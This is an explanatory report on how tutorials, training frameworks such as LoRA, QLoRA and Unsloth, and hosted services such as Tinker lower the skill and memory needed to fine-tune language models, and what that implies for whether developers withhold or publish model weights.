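# How tutorials and easy training tools lower the expertise needed to train AI models, and what this means for withholding weights

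## What training a model involves and who can get the weights

Systems such as ChatGPT run on large statistical models, which developers train on data instead of programming by hand. A few years ago only specialist teams could train or adapt such models. Free code, tutorials, published recipes and rented training services now let people with little experience do parts of that work, though by no means all of it. Every developer of a model has to decide whether to publish the file that contains it or keep the file private. Easier training makes withholding a model less effective if outsiders can readily build an equal one, but it can also let them do more with a published model by altering it. The size of both effects depends on what training consists of, what it costs, and how much of a model an outsider can get.

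### Weights

A language model processes text through many layers of simple units. The connections between the units differ in strength, and the numbers that represent these strengths are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review to which more than 100 experts contributed, explains that whenever the model makes a mistake on a training example, the training program adjusts the weights a little so that the model does better. After a very large number of these adjustments, the weights hold what the model has learned.

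Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. It needs 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and 405 gigabytes at 8 bits, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantisation. A file of that size fits on an ordinary hard disk, and copying it costs next to nothing, however much the model cost to train.

### From raw text to a finished model

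Developers begin with pre-training, in which they collect a huge body of text, clean it, remove duplicates, and train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, describes the usual scale as tens of terabytes of text and thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), running for up to several months. Bengio and colleagues put the number of chips for leading models in the tens or hundreds of thousands. The resulting base model writes fluent text and has absorbed many facts, but it continues a passage more naturally than it answers a question.

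The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models, including an unusually full record of such a run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the schedule for training a model with 32 billion weights. The main run, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024. The team then trained the model for a day and a half on a smaller, richer dataset with a lot of mathematics and code, and for about a day on long documents. Including crashes and restarts, these stages took about 47 days, and post-training took another nine. At $2 per GPU-hour (one chip working for one hour), the 56 days cost $2.75 million.

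Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant or reasoner, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, they show it a better and a worse answer to the same request and adjust the weights to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This last step now uses a lot of energy for models that reason at length before they reply. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that Olmo 3's answers during this step averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and that writing them took 87% of the energy spent on post-training the larger reasoning model. Post-training also involves more guesswork. Ettinger and colleagues ran each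 stage several times with different settings, because they could not yet work out from theory which settings suit a given base model.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a chosen purpose, such as legal drafting or use in a minority language. It shares techniques with post-training, but people can fine-tune a model they had no part in building. Habibi gives 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a common amount. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers managed with about 1,000, written by a stronger model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train while the original ones stay fixed, lower the cost further.

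Fine-tuning can also be a large project. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the computing used for SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. SEA-LION's builders trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model on another 200 billion tokens, then on nearly 17 million pairs of instructions and answers. The table compares this with the stages of Olmo 3 and of EngGPT2, a much cheaper model whose costs *EngGPT2* (2026) reports. Its cost figures are GPU-hours multiplied by $2, or by €2 for EngGPT2.

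| Work | GPU-hours | Rough cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, base model | 1,121,000 | $2.2 million | Morrison and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-training into a chat model | 7,100 | $14,000 | Morrison and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-training into a reasoning model | 97,000 | $193,000 | Morrison and colleagues |
| EngGPT2, all stages | 250,000 | €500,000 | *EngGPT2* |
| EngGPT2, post-training alone | 4,000 | €8,000 | *EngGPT2* |
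| SEA-LION 70B, adapted from Llama | 76,000 | $152,000 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |

The Olmo base figure includes one round of fine-tuning that the chat and reasoning models share, so the gap between the first row and the next two is a little smaller than it looks, though still very wide. Turning the base model into a chat model took well under 1% of the computing used for the base.

All of these prices are for final runs, when the developers already know what to do, and working that out costs more. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole Olmo 3 family, 82% of which went to experiments, failed runs and comparisons of settings. That share was lowest for pre-training, at about 69%, and above 91% for every stage of post-training. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, computing for the family cost nearly $17 million, not counting time on a government supercomputer that the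 team used to generate training data.

### The four inputs

Computing power, data, published methods and skilled people go into every stage, in different proportions.

Habibi notes that how well a model predicts text depends largely on its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. A group with few chips therefore cannot fully make up the difference through ingenuity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in 2024 that the hardware and energy cost of final training runs for leading models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Bengio and colleagues now put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

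Data determines much of what a model knows and can do, and collecting it is laborious. The Olmo team gathered about nine trillion tokens of cleaned text for a pre-training mix of about six trillion, and wrote new software to remove duplicates and convert academic PDFs to plain text. Post-training needs much less data, but it has to be of higher quality, such as worked solutions, graded answers, and problems with checkable results. People used to write most of this data, but models increasingly generate it.

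Newcomers can learn from published methods what to try and what to skip. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs took 9.6% of research computing at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If the rest is exploration, a follower who learns what worked could in principle skip much of it. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle whether followers really do. Epoch AI is sceptical in another publication, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spent far more on experiments than on final runs. Developers also differ in how much they publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* (2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems. Most developers issue a technical paper or "model card"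 with each release, but *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) observes that these seldom contain enough to reproduce the model.

Skilled people choose the data, keep a thousand chips running and notice when a run is going wrong. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates put research staff at 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, with most of the rest going on hardware. More recent filings suggest a smaller share at two companies. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Z.ai spent $72 million on staff of all kinds and $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent $48 million and $142 million over nine months. Spending somewhat understates how much training depends on skilled people, because they are scarce as well as expensive. The Olmo 3 paper lists nearly seventy authors, about thirty of them core contributors, for a model well short of the frontier.

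Someone who starts from an existing model's weights doesn't have to pay for the computing and data used in pre-training, and benefits from the experts' choices that shaped those weights. So the money and expertise others need to train a model depend heavily on whether the developer releases the weights.

### Degrees of access

Developers have more release options than "open" and "closed". Bengio and colleagues order them so that each one lets outsiders do more than the one before.

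At the lowest level of access, the developer uses the model only internally, as in their example of Google's Flamingo. Outsiders cannot query or alter the model, and they know only what the developer discloses or what leaks. Even that can help competitors a little, since Denain and Wu list knowing that something is possible among the things followers learn from leaders.

The next kind of access is through a chat window or a programming interface, which lets a customer's own software send requests. The model stays on the company's machines. Customers can use everything the company allows it to do and build products on it, but they cannot read the weights or keep an old version running after the company retires it. The company keeps a good deal of control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring, rate limits, detection of odd behaviour, updated safeguards and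 the power to cut someone off. Outsiders can still collect the model's answers and distil them into a model of their own. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose.

Some companies also offer a hosted training service. The customer uploads examples, the company fine-tunes the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the altered version through the same interface. Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as a case of this. The customer can change how the model behaves, within the methods and settings on offer, without holding the weights. The company can inspect the examples and refuse the job.

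A developer that sells access to a model without releasing its weights is still withholding them. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines such a release as the complete weights, a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. A researcher can then see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, whereas a closed service may return only the finished answer. Anyone can also fine-tune the model, quantise it, combine it with others, remove its safeguards and share the result without telling the developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) documents that some publishers on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, ask people to accept terms or give an email address before downloading. This does little to restrain someone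 who already has a copy, and Hugging Face can remove a model from its site but can't delete the copies people have downloaded.

Solaiman and colleagues stress that being able to download a model's weights doesn't mean being able to use them. They estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B at home takes at least eight H100 GPUs, which cost about $200,000, and that full fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or more than 40 H100s. Most people would rent the GPUs or choose a smaller model. Solaiman and colleagues note that an 8-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning system runs on a personal computer. Publishers also differ in which weights they release. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba published the finished Qwen 3 32B but not its base model, so outsiders have to start from a model that Alibaba has already trained to be an assistant.

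An outsider who has a model's weights still can't recreate them without the training data and code, which most open-weight developers don't release. The Olmo 3 release contains both, along with intermediate versions of the model from each stage and the training logs, so that others can rerun a stage, change it, or trace a piece of the model's reasoning to text it learned from. BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, also came with weights, data and code, but its licence forbids certain uses. Press releases often use "open source" for models that are only open-weight, and people disagree about what the term should mean. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes a continuing dispute over the Open Source Initiative's definition, which accepts a detailed description of the data in place of the data itself.

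Weights can also be released without the developer's consent. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft, but they doubted that AI data centres could keep out the best-resourced attackers.

Easier training could therefore affect both withheld and published models. When a developer withholds a model, tutorials, shared code and rented services may help others train a rival, which would reduce the number of groups that withholding stops (its marginal effect). Training a rival from scratch takes all four inputs, and pre-training alone needs more computing than most groups can pay for. Some groups avoid that expense by post-training a published base model until it competes with the withheld one. When a developer has published a model, the same tools may help people change it in ways the developer tried to prevent. They may need only the weights,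 a modest set of examples and a few rented chips.

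## What counts as expertise in training models

A group that has the weights, the examples and the rented chips still has to know how to use them. Skill is hard to separate from money, because a group with money can hire skilled people and can also pay for the mistakes of unskilled ones. The Olmo team used most of its computing on experiments and failed runs, and a less experienced team would probably have needed more computing to get the same result. One way to separate skill from money is to ask what could still stop a group that can already pay for the chips, the data and several months of work.

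A group that wants to train a model may lack the knowledge to do it. It can get some of this knowledge by reading papers, manuals and code. The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Tutorials spread written knowledge at almost no cost, so how far they lower the barrier to training models depends on how much of the necessary knowledge is tacit.

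### Written and tacit knowledge

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to build a laser when money was not a major obstacle and the instructions were public. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser in early 1970. It was a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and nobody else had got one to work much above half that pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for items that any laser laboratory would own. Someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

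Nobody Collins spoke to had built a laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was already a considerable literature. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them, and they often needed another visit after a first attempt failed. Their teachers had all built a working laser themselves. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

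Secrecy explains part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough for others to repeat the work, and rival universities tended to answer a visitor's questions without volunteering more. But the builders also did not know which details mattered. One laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and a Canadian scientist noticed this only because of his earlier experience. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group could not make the electrodes. Another British group filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

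Collins left open the possibility that written instructions could be enough. He allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and he thought the field was young enough to suit his argument unusually well. One later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. The American group that set out to follow it first phoned its authors to check the tolerances.

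Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, later distinguished five kinds of knowledge that a personal visit can convey. They include tricks that people hide or have no space to print, details that one side never thinks to mention and the other never thinks to ask about, and things that can be shown but not described. They also include habits whose importance nobody has noticed, and abilities, like speaking a native language, that people use without knowing how.

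Code passes on some of this knowledge without a visit. An engineer can publish the exact program that trained a model, and anyone who runs it repeats all the author's choices, including those whose importance the author never noticed. But the program does not include the reasons for those choices or the alternatives that failed, and it may not suit different data or a different set of chips. *The Smol Training Playbook* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes training as something teams learn by doing.

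Unlike laser builders in 1971, people training AI models can now read some of the practical knowledge that code leaves out, because some developers write it down. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects. One of them, from the Allen Institute for AI, singled out the training logs that BigScience and Meta had released for BLOOM and OPT, which contain hundreds of pages on what can go wrong during pre-training.

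### A ladder of four skills

The skills used to train models fall roughly into four levels, and tacit knowledge matters more at the higher ones. The lowest is running a recipe that someone else has written. The second is choosing the data and judging whether the new model is better than the old one, and the third is working out why a run is failing. The highest is designing a run that nobody has published. Tutorials, training frameworks (reusable code that runs training, across many chips if necessary) and hosted training services each replace different skills.

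| Skill | Tutorial | Framework | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a given recipe | Teaches the steps | Performs most of them | Performs all of them |
| Choosing data and judging the result | Gives rules and warnings | May include standard tests | Leaves most of it to the customer |
| Diagnosing a failing run | Lists known faults | Prevents some faults in the code | Handles faults in machines and code, but not in the customer's examples |
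| Designing an unpublished run | Shows how others chose | Makes experiments quicker to set up | Restricts the customer to the methods on offer |

Running a recipe is the only kind of expertise that easy training tools make almost entirely unnecessary. A hosted service is a good example of what Collins calls a "turnkey" method, in which someone packages a difficult procedure so that users no longer need the tacit knowledge behind it.

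Choosing data and judging results are harder to build into a tool because they depend on what the user wants, and beginners can get them wrong without noticing. *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021), in a review of earlier work with adults, reports that non-experts tended to trust their models more than experts did, and that some treated accuracy as the only measure of success. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) lists data leakage as a common pitfall, in which information from the test data slips into training, so the model scores well on the test and badly in use. Written advice helps, such as *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021), which is written for research students and covers everything from the checks to make before building a model to reporting results fairly. But a reader has to suspect a good score before looking up what might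 have inflated it. All of this work concerns conventional machine learning, mostly small models that sort things into categories. Judging a chatbot is presumably harder, since its answers are open-ended.

Diagnosing a failing training run resembles a problem with sapphire crystals that Collins described in 2000. A team in Moscow had reported for about twenty years that the crystals go on vibrating for an exceptionally long time, while Western laboratories kept measuring much lower values. Almost any flaw in the apparatus drains energy from the crystal, so a low reading might mean a poor crystal or poor technique. The Glasgow group had tended to accept a figure once several runs agreed on it. By watching a visitor from Moscow, they learned to keep making tiny changes for days before believing a figure, and they obtained the high value in June 1999, during his second visit.

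A disappointing model presents the same puzzle, because the cause may be weak data or a fault that harms learning without stopping the run. The Allen Institute developer told Linåker and colleagues that his team had found a bug in how PyTorch, a widely used training toolkit, shuffled numbers. Another team named the bug in a technical report, and by his account the maintainers fixed it within about 48 hours. Finding a fault like this takes experience, but once someone has documented and fixed it, beginners can avoid it by installing the corrected software.

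Published recipes also make design work unnecessary. A Hugging Face developer told Linåker and colleagues that DeepSeek had built a dataset for training a strong mathematics model but had not released it. Hugging Face therefore built and published a similar one, so that others could train on it without the expert judgement needed to build it. Design remains difficult mainly for people who want to go beyond what others have published.

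### Two senses of "lowering the expertise needed"

The claim that tools lower the expertise needed to train a model can mean that people need less skill to get some result, or less skill to match the best result. Getting some result can become easy while matching the best remains just as hard.

A student can open a ready-made notebook (a document that mixes explanations with code the reader can run), pick a small open-weight model, add a few hundred examples and have a fine-tuned model by the end of the afternoon. Getting a result this way takes very little skill. Complete beginners can do something similar on a smaller scale. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes homework in which students with no teaching in machine learning chose datasets and settings, then trained and fine-tuned small language models in a web browser. The researchers studied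 how the students explained the models' odd output, and did not measure how good the models were or how much the students learned.

It is harder to tell whether the notebook also helps the student match the best result, since the finished model may be impressive only because the base model was. A fair test would compare the student's model with the base model, and with one that an experienced practitioner trains with the same base model, examples and chips. On a narrow task with clean examples, the practitioner may do no better, in which case the notebook has replaced skill for that task. If the examples are poor or the tests misleading, the student's model could be worse than the base model without the student realising.

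If a tool makes every choice, including the data, the settings and when to stop, and the user only describes what the model should do, getting a result takes almost no skill. Whether that result matches the best one depends on how good the tool's choices are. If they were as good as a leading team's, the tool would lower the expertise needed both to get a result and to match the best one. AI agents that run their own experiments are the most ambitious attempt at this. The user would still not be an expert, and might not be able to tell when the tool had chosen badly.

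People who want to replace a withheld model need the skill to match a strong result, and that standard rises as the leading developers improve. Altering a published model often takes less skill because the result only has to be good enough for a particular purpose, so a tool that makes it easy to get some result may be enough.

### Evidence that skill holds people back

In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published a survey that compared talent with computing power as a limit on AI research. Most of the answers date from June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 500 responses from researchers and engineers in the United States. Of these respondents, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant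 recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of computing power. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy computing power.

The budget question is more informative than the other, since people can consider talent important without being short of it. Even so, the survey is weak evidence about training large models now. Gelles and colleagues found that 43% of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of computing power in the previous two years, but researchers may only consider projects that fit the machines they have. Limited computing power had led 76% to revise a project at least sometimes, and the respondents who used the most were also the most worried about getting enough. The survey sampled published authors and people in technical jobs, so it cannot show what stops a beginner.

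The interviews by Linåker and colleagues are more recent and deal directly with language models. A developer at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said that any team would find it very challenging to write training code for a large model without open code to start from, then added, "It is impossible already." The developer may have been exaggerating somewhat, but works at a professional laboratory, so frameworks seem to replace a skill that even specialists would struggle to supply themselves. Extending a framework still takes rare expertise. A developer at EleutherAI, a research group that maintains the GPT-NeoX framework, said that major outside contributions were uncommon, partly because few people have the skills and partly because the work is enormous.

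The Polish case comes closest to separating the need for skill from the need for computing power. Poland's Cyfronet supercomputing centre offered the SpeakLeash Foundation, a non-profit, machine time to create a language model. The foundation's developer said that a small internal team still did most of the training because it takes "very specialised knowledge". He doubted that Poland had many more such experts, and thought that involving 300 people would be inefficient. By his account, skill was scarce, but the project did not need many people who had it. Others in the same interviews stressed the lack of hardware.

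Linåker and colleagues chose mainly successful, well-known projects and acknowledge that failed ones may be missing. This matters here because projects that failed for lack of skill would be the most informative. Several interviewees also work for organisations that build frameworks, and may be inclined to think frameworks are essential.

Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial comparing models trained by novices who were given a tutorial with models trained by novices who were not. The closest studies compare one easy tool with another. In *DuetML* (2024), people with no AI experience trained models on two nearly identical systems, only one of which had AI helpers. In *CUVE* (2026), 16 people, some of them novices, built models with both a visual tool and ready-made blocks of Python code, after an experimenter walked them through each.

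Research on dangerous knowledge offers a better template. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) measured how much an unreleased AI model helped non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, beyond what ordinary internet access provided. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, ended up with 527 usable teams, and tried to balance prior experience with language models across three groups.

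A trial of training tutorials could recruit people who can program but have never trained a model, and randomly assign them to work with a framework's bare documentation, a full tutorial or a hosted service. Experienced practitioners would do the same task, and everyone would get the same base model and computing budget. The share of novices who finished would show how much skill it takes to get any result, and the gap between their scores and the practitioners' on a hidden test would show how much it takes to get a good one. Researchers could also ask participants to predict their own scores, plant a fault in the code for them to find, and end with a task that no tutorial covers. The hardest part might be keeping the documentation-only group from using tutorials, since they could ask a chatbot for one.

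## How tools have made fine-tuning easier

Even without such a trial, anyone can check which obstacles the tools have removed, because the largest, memory, can be measured. A graphics card that could easily run a model often had far too little memory to train it. Two methods, published in 2021 and 2023, removed most of the difference in memory between running and training a model. Programmers then built both into free frameworks, and companies began to offer the whole process, including the chips, as a paid service.

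### Why training needs more memory than running

A model with 7 billion weights is small by current standards but large enough to be useful. Running it at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight takes 14 GB of memory. Fine-tuning every weight in the standard way requires storing four numbers per weight. Two are the weight itself and its gradient, which measures how a small change to the weight would affect the model's error on the current examples. The optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights, keeps the other two, which are running averages of the gradient and of its square. At 32 bits (4 bytes) each, the four numbers take 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB for the model. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and most gaming cards have 24 GB or less.

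Storing the weights and gradients at 16 bits, and only the two averages at 32, reduces the total to 12 bytes per weight, or 84 GB. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that fully fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights takes more than 780 GB of memory, which is also about 12 bytes per weight. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the rule of thumb that full fine-tuning takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

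### Training a small correction

The leading type of adapter comes from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. Hu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, instead kept W fixed and added the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so a program can add it to W, but B and A together contain only 131,072 numbers, 0.78% as many as W. The shared dimension, 16 here, is the adapter's rank. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction but uses more memory.

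Every number in B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins. After training, the user can permanently add BA into W without changing the model's size or speed, or keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it in when needed. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues calculated that an adapter took 35 MB, against 350 GB for the model. One hundred customised versions would need about 354 GB of storage instead of 35 TB.

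Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to one task requires only a simple change, even though the model is complicated. In their tests on GPT-3, a change of rank one or two could suffice, while the full rank of a matrix was as high as 12,288.

Freezing the original weights saves memory because they then need no gradients or running averages. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of its weights alone at 16 bits each. In the 7-billion-weight example, 0.78% is about 55 million trainable numbers, which take less than 1 GB even at 16 bytes each. Nearly all the memory still needed is for storing the original weights.

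### Squeezing the original weights

Dettmers and colleagues reduced that storage by quantising the frozen weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, so that 7 billion of them take 3.5 GB. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the rounding is coarse. To reduce the error, the program splits the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. It also places the 16 values close together around zero, where most weights lie, and further apart at the extremes.

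Earlier methods of quantising a model worked for running it but failed during training. QLoRA keeps the stored 4-bit weights fixed, converts them to 16 bits for each multiplication, and trains only the adapters, which stay at 16 bits. If the graphics card briefly runs out of memory, the optimiser's data can move to the computer's main memory.

| Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model | Original weights | Gradients, optimiser and any adapter | Total |
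|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, everything at 32 bits | 28 GB | 84 GB | 112 GB |
| All weights, with weights and gradients at 16 bits | 14 GB | 70 GB | 84 GB |
| Adapter at rank 16, original weights at 16 bits | 14 GB | about 0.9 GB | about 15 GB |
| Adapter at rank 16, original weights at 4 bits | 3.5 GB | about 0.9 GB | about 4.4 GB |

These totals are minimums. Training also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the texts and the number processed at once, and quantising software normally leaves some layers at higher precision. Dettmers and colleagues measured 5 GB for a 4-bit model with 7 billion weights, before adding anything else. In *FinLoRA* (2024), which adapted models to financial tasks, training an adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 took 8.3 GB with the original weights at 4 bits and 30.9 GB at 16 bits. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient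 fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), a survey, gives about 12 GB for a 7-billion-weight model. The real requirement is therefore two or three times the theoretical one, but a good gaming card can meet it.

Larger models have also become easier to fine-tune. Dettmers and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-weight model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, which fits on one professional card, and did the training in 24 hours. They trained the 33-billion-weight version on a single consumer card in less than 12 hours. Before that, even a skilled person with that card would have had to use a smaller model.

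### How much quality adapters cost

Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters with full fine-tuning on several Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512. To make the comparison fair, it searched for the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) in every condition. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked reasoning, adapters of sufficient rank did as well as full fine-tuning and needed about a third less calculation. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning takes roughly 3N² multiplications per token. An adapter run can skip N² of these, which compute gradients for the frozen weights, but an adapter of rank R adds about 6NR. With N at 4,096 and R at 16, the adapter run needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

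Adapters fell behind when the training data contained more information than they could hold, which rules them out for anything resembling pre-training. But they worked for reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab explains that each attempt supplies about one bit of information if the only feedback is whether the answer was right. Its run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplied about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama has 3 million numbers to store them.

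The company sells adapter training, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its supervised fine-tuning tests also measured how well the models predicted text, not the quality of their answers. Baseten (2025), also a vendor, reached a similar conclusion on a more practical task, writing clinical notes. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, while those of ranks 1 and 4 began to fall short at that size. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weights with very different structures, so two models could score the same on the task they were trained for and still differ elsewhere.

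Matching the quality of full fine-tuning also depends on settings that a beginner would have no reason to guess. Hu and colleagues had attached adapters only to the matrices in a model's attention layers, which relate words to one another, and many people copied them. Dettmers and colleagues found in 2023 that this could not match full fine-tuning and that adapters had to go on all the layers. Thinking Machines Lab confirmed this and reported that the best learning rate for an adapter is about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. Someone who reused the ordinary learning rate would get a worse model without any error message. *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide in Hugging Face's training documentation, now turns these findings into instructions that people can copy. Researchers are also trying to remove these choices altogether. *LoFT*, by Tastan and colleagues, describes a type of adapter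 that no longer needs one of the usual settings.

### What frameworks do

Without a framework, a programmer fine-tuning a model would have to write code for many steps, most of them unrelated to the model's purpose. Hugging Face's free libraries handle these steps. Transformers downloads and loads the weights, and can also quantise them. TRL puts each example into the exact layout the model requires, with the right markers between question and answer, because a model trained on the wrong layout can perform badly for no visible reason. PEFT attaches the adapters. TRL then runs the training loop, which feeds in examples, calculates gradients, adjusts the adapter and saves a copy at intervals. Accelerate spreads the work over several chips. After training, the user can merge the adapter into the model or publish it separately.

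Other frameworks package the same steps so that the user writes less code, or none. Axolotl reads the whole job from one settings file, which people can share and rerun. LLaMA-Factory offers menus in a web browser. Unsloth replaces the heaviest calculations with versions that run faster and use less memory, and its makers publish notebooks for which users supply little more than a set of examples. Dettmers and colleagues added QLoRA to Hugging Face's libraries when they published it, so users could apply it by changing a few settings, without understanding the mathematics.

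People using training frameworks can still run into hardware limits. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a Qwen model with 30 billion weights that takes about 18 GB in 4-bit form. The software converts the model while loading it, so it briefly needs about 80 GB of disk space and ordinary memory. A beginner who has checked only the graphics card's memory may see the program crash before training starts.

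Reinforcement learning is harder to fit on the card, which may also have to hold a second program that writes the answers to be scored. *What Broke & Why* describes an Unsloth option that clears this program's weights from the card while they are idle. In one run, the option raised the longest text that would fit from 3,600 tokens to 6,100. An engineer had to work out what caused the original crashes, but other people only need to recognise that memory is the problem, know that the option exists, and turn it on.

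### What a hosted service does

A framework can reduce the memory a model needs, but the largest models still won't fit on one GPU. A model with a trillion weights takes 500 GB at 4 bits, so it needs at least seven H100s, not counting working memory. Someone has to rent those chips, connect them and restart the job when one fails.

Thinking Machines Lab sells a service called Tinker that does this. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the company in February 2025 and launched Tinker that October, at first for people on a waiting list. It opened to everybody in December. The customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer, and the company carries out the training on its own chips. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation lists four main commands:

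- `forward_backward` takes a batch of examples and a measure of error, and calculates the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to adjust the adapter.
- `sample` makes the model write something, so that the customer can inspect it or score it.
- `save_state` stores the current version.

A basic fine-tuning job repeats `forward_backward` and `optim_step` until the examples run out. For reinforcement learning, the program first calls `sample` to generate answers, then scores them and sends the scores back as part of the error measure. To switch to another model, the customer changes only the model's name in the program.

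| Task | Framework on the user's own or rented chips | Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | User | Company |
| Fitting the model into memory | Framework, with settings from the user | Company |
| Running the training loop | Framework | Customer writes a short loop or copies a published one |
| Spreading work over many chips | Framework, with settings from the user | Company |
| Recovering from a hardware failure | User restarts from a saved copy | Company |
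| Choosing examples and judging the result | User | Customer |

Tinker therefore requires more programming from a beginner than LLaMA-Factory does. Its documentation describes it as "not a magic black box", and VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here* contrasts it with drag-and-drop tools. But Tinker removes the need for engineers who can run large groups of chips, a skill that SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) calls highly specialised. Nous Research found the service "very simple to integrate" with its existing software, but it trains models itself and its staff are not beginners. For users who want to write less code, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook* supplies ready-made recipes, and The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that users can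 fine-tune one of the company's smaller models in a web browser.

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says that before Tinker launched, post-training meant hiring an infrastructure team, finding GPUs and debugging failed runs. That is fair for the biggest models but exaggerated for small ones, which people had been fine-tuning on single GPUs since at least 2023.

Tinker trains only adapters, partly because they use less memory and partly because they let many customers share the same GPUs. Moritz and Griggs (2025), who work on a similar open system, explain that this sharing lowers the price. The company can keep one copy of the frozen model loaded and apply a different adapter for each customer. The October 2025 documentation listed full fine-tuning as a future feature, but the current version still offers only adapters.

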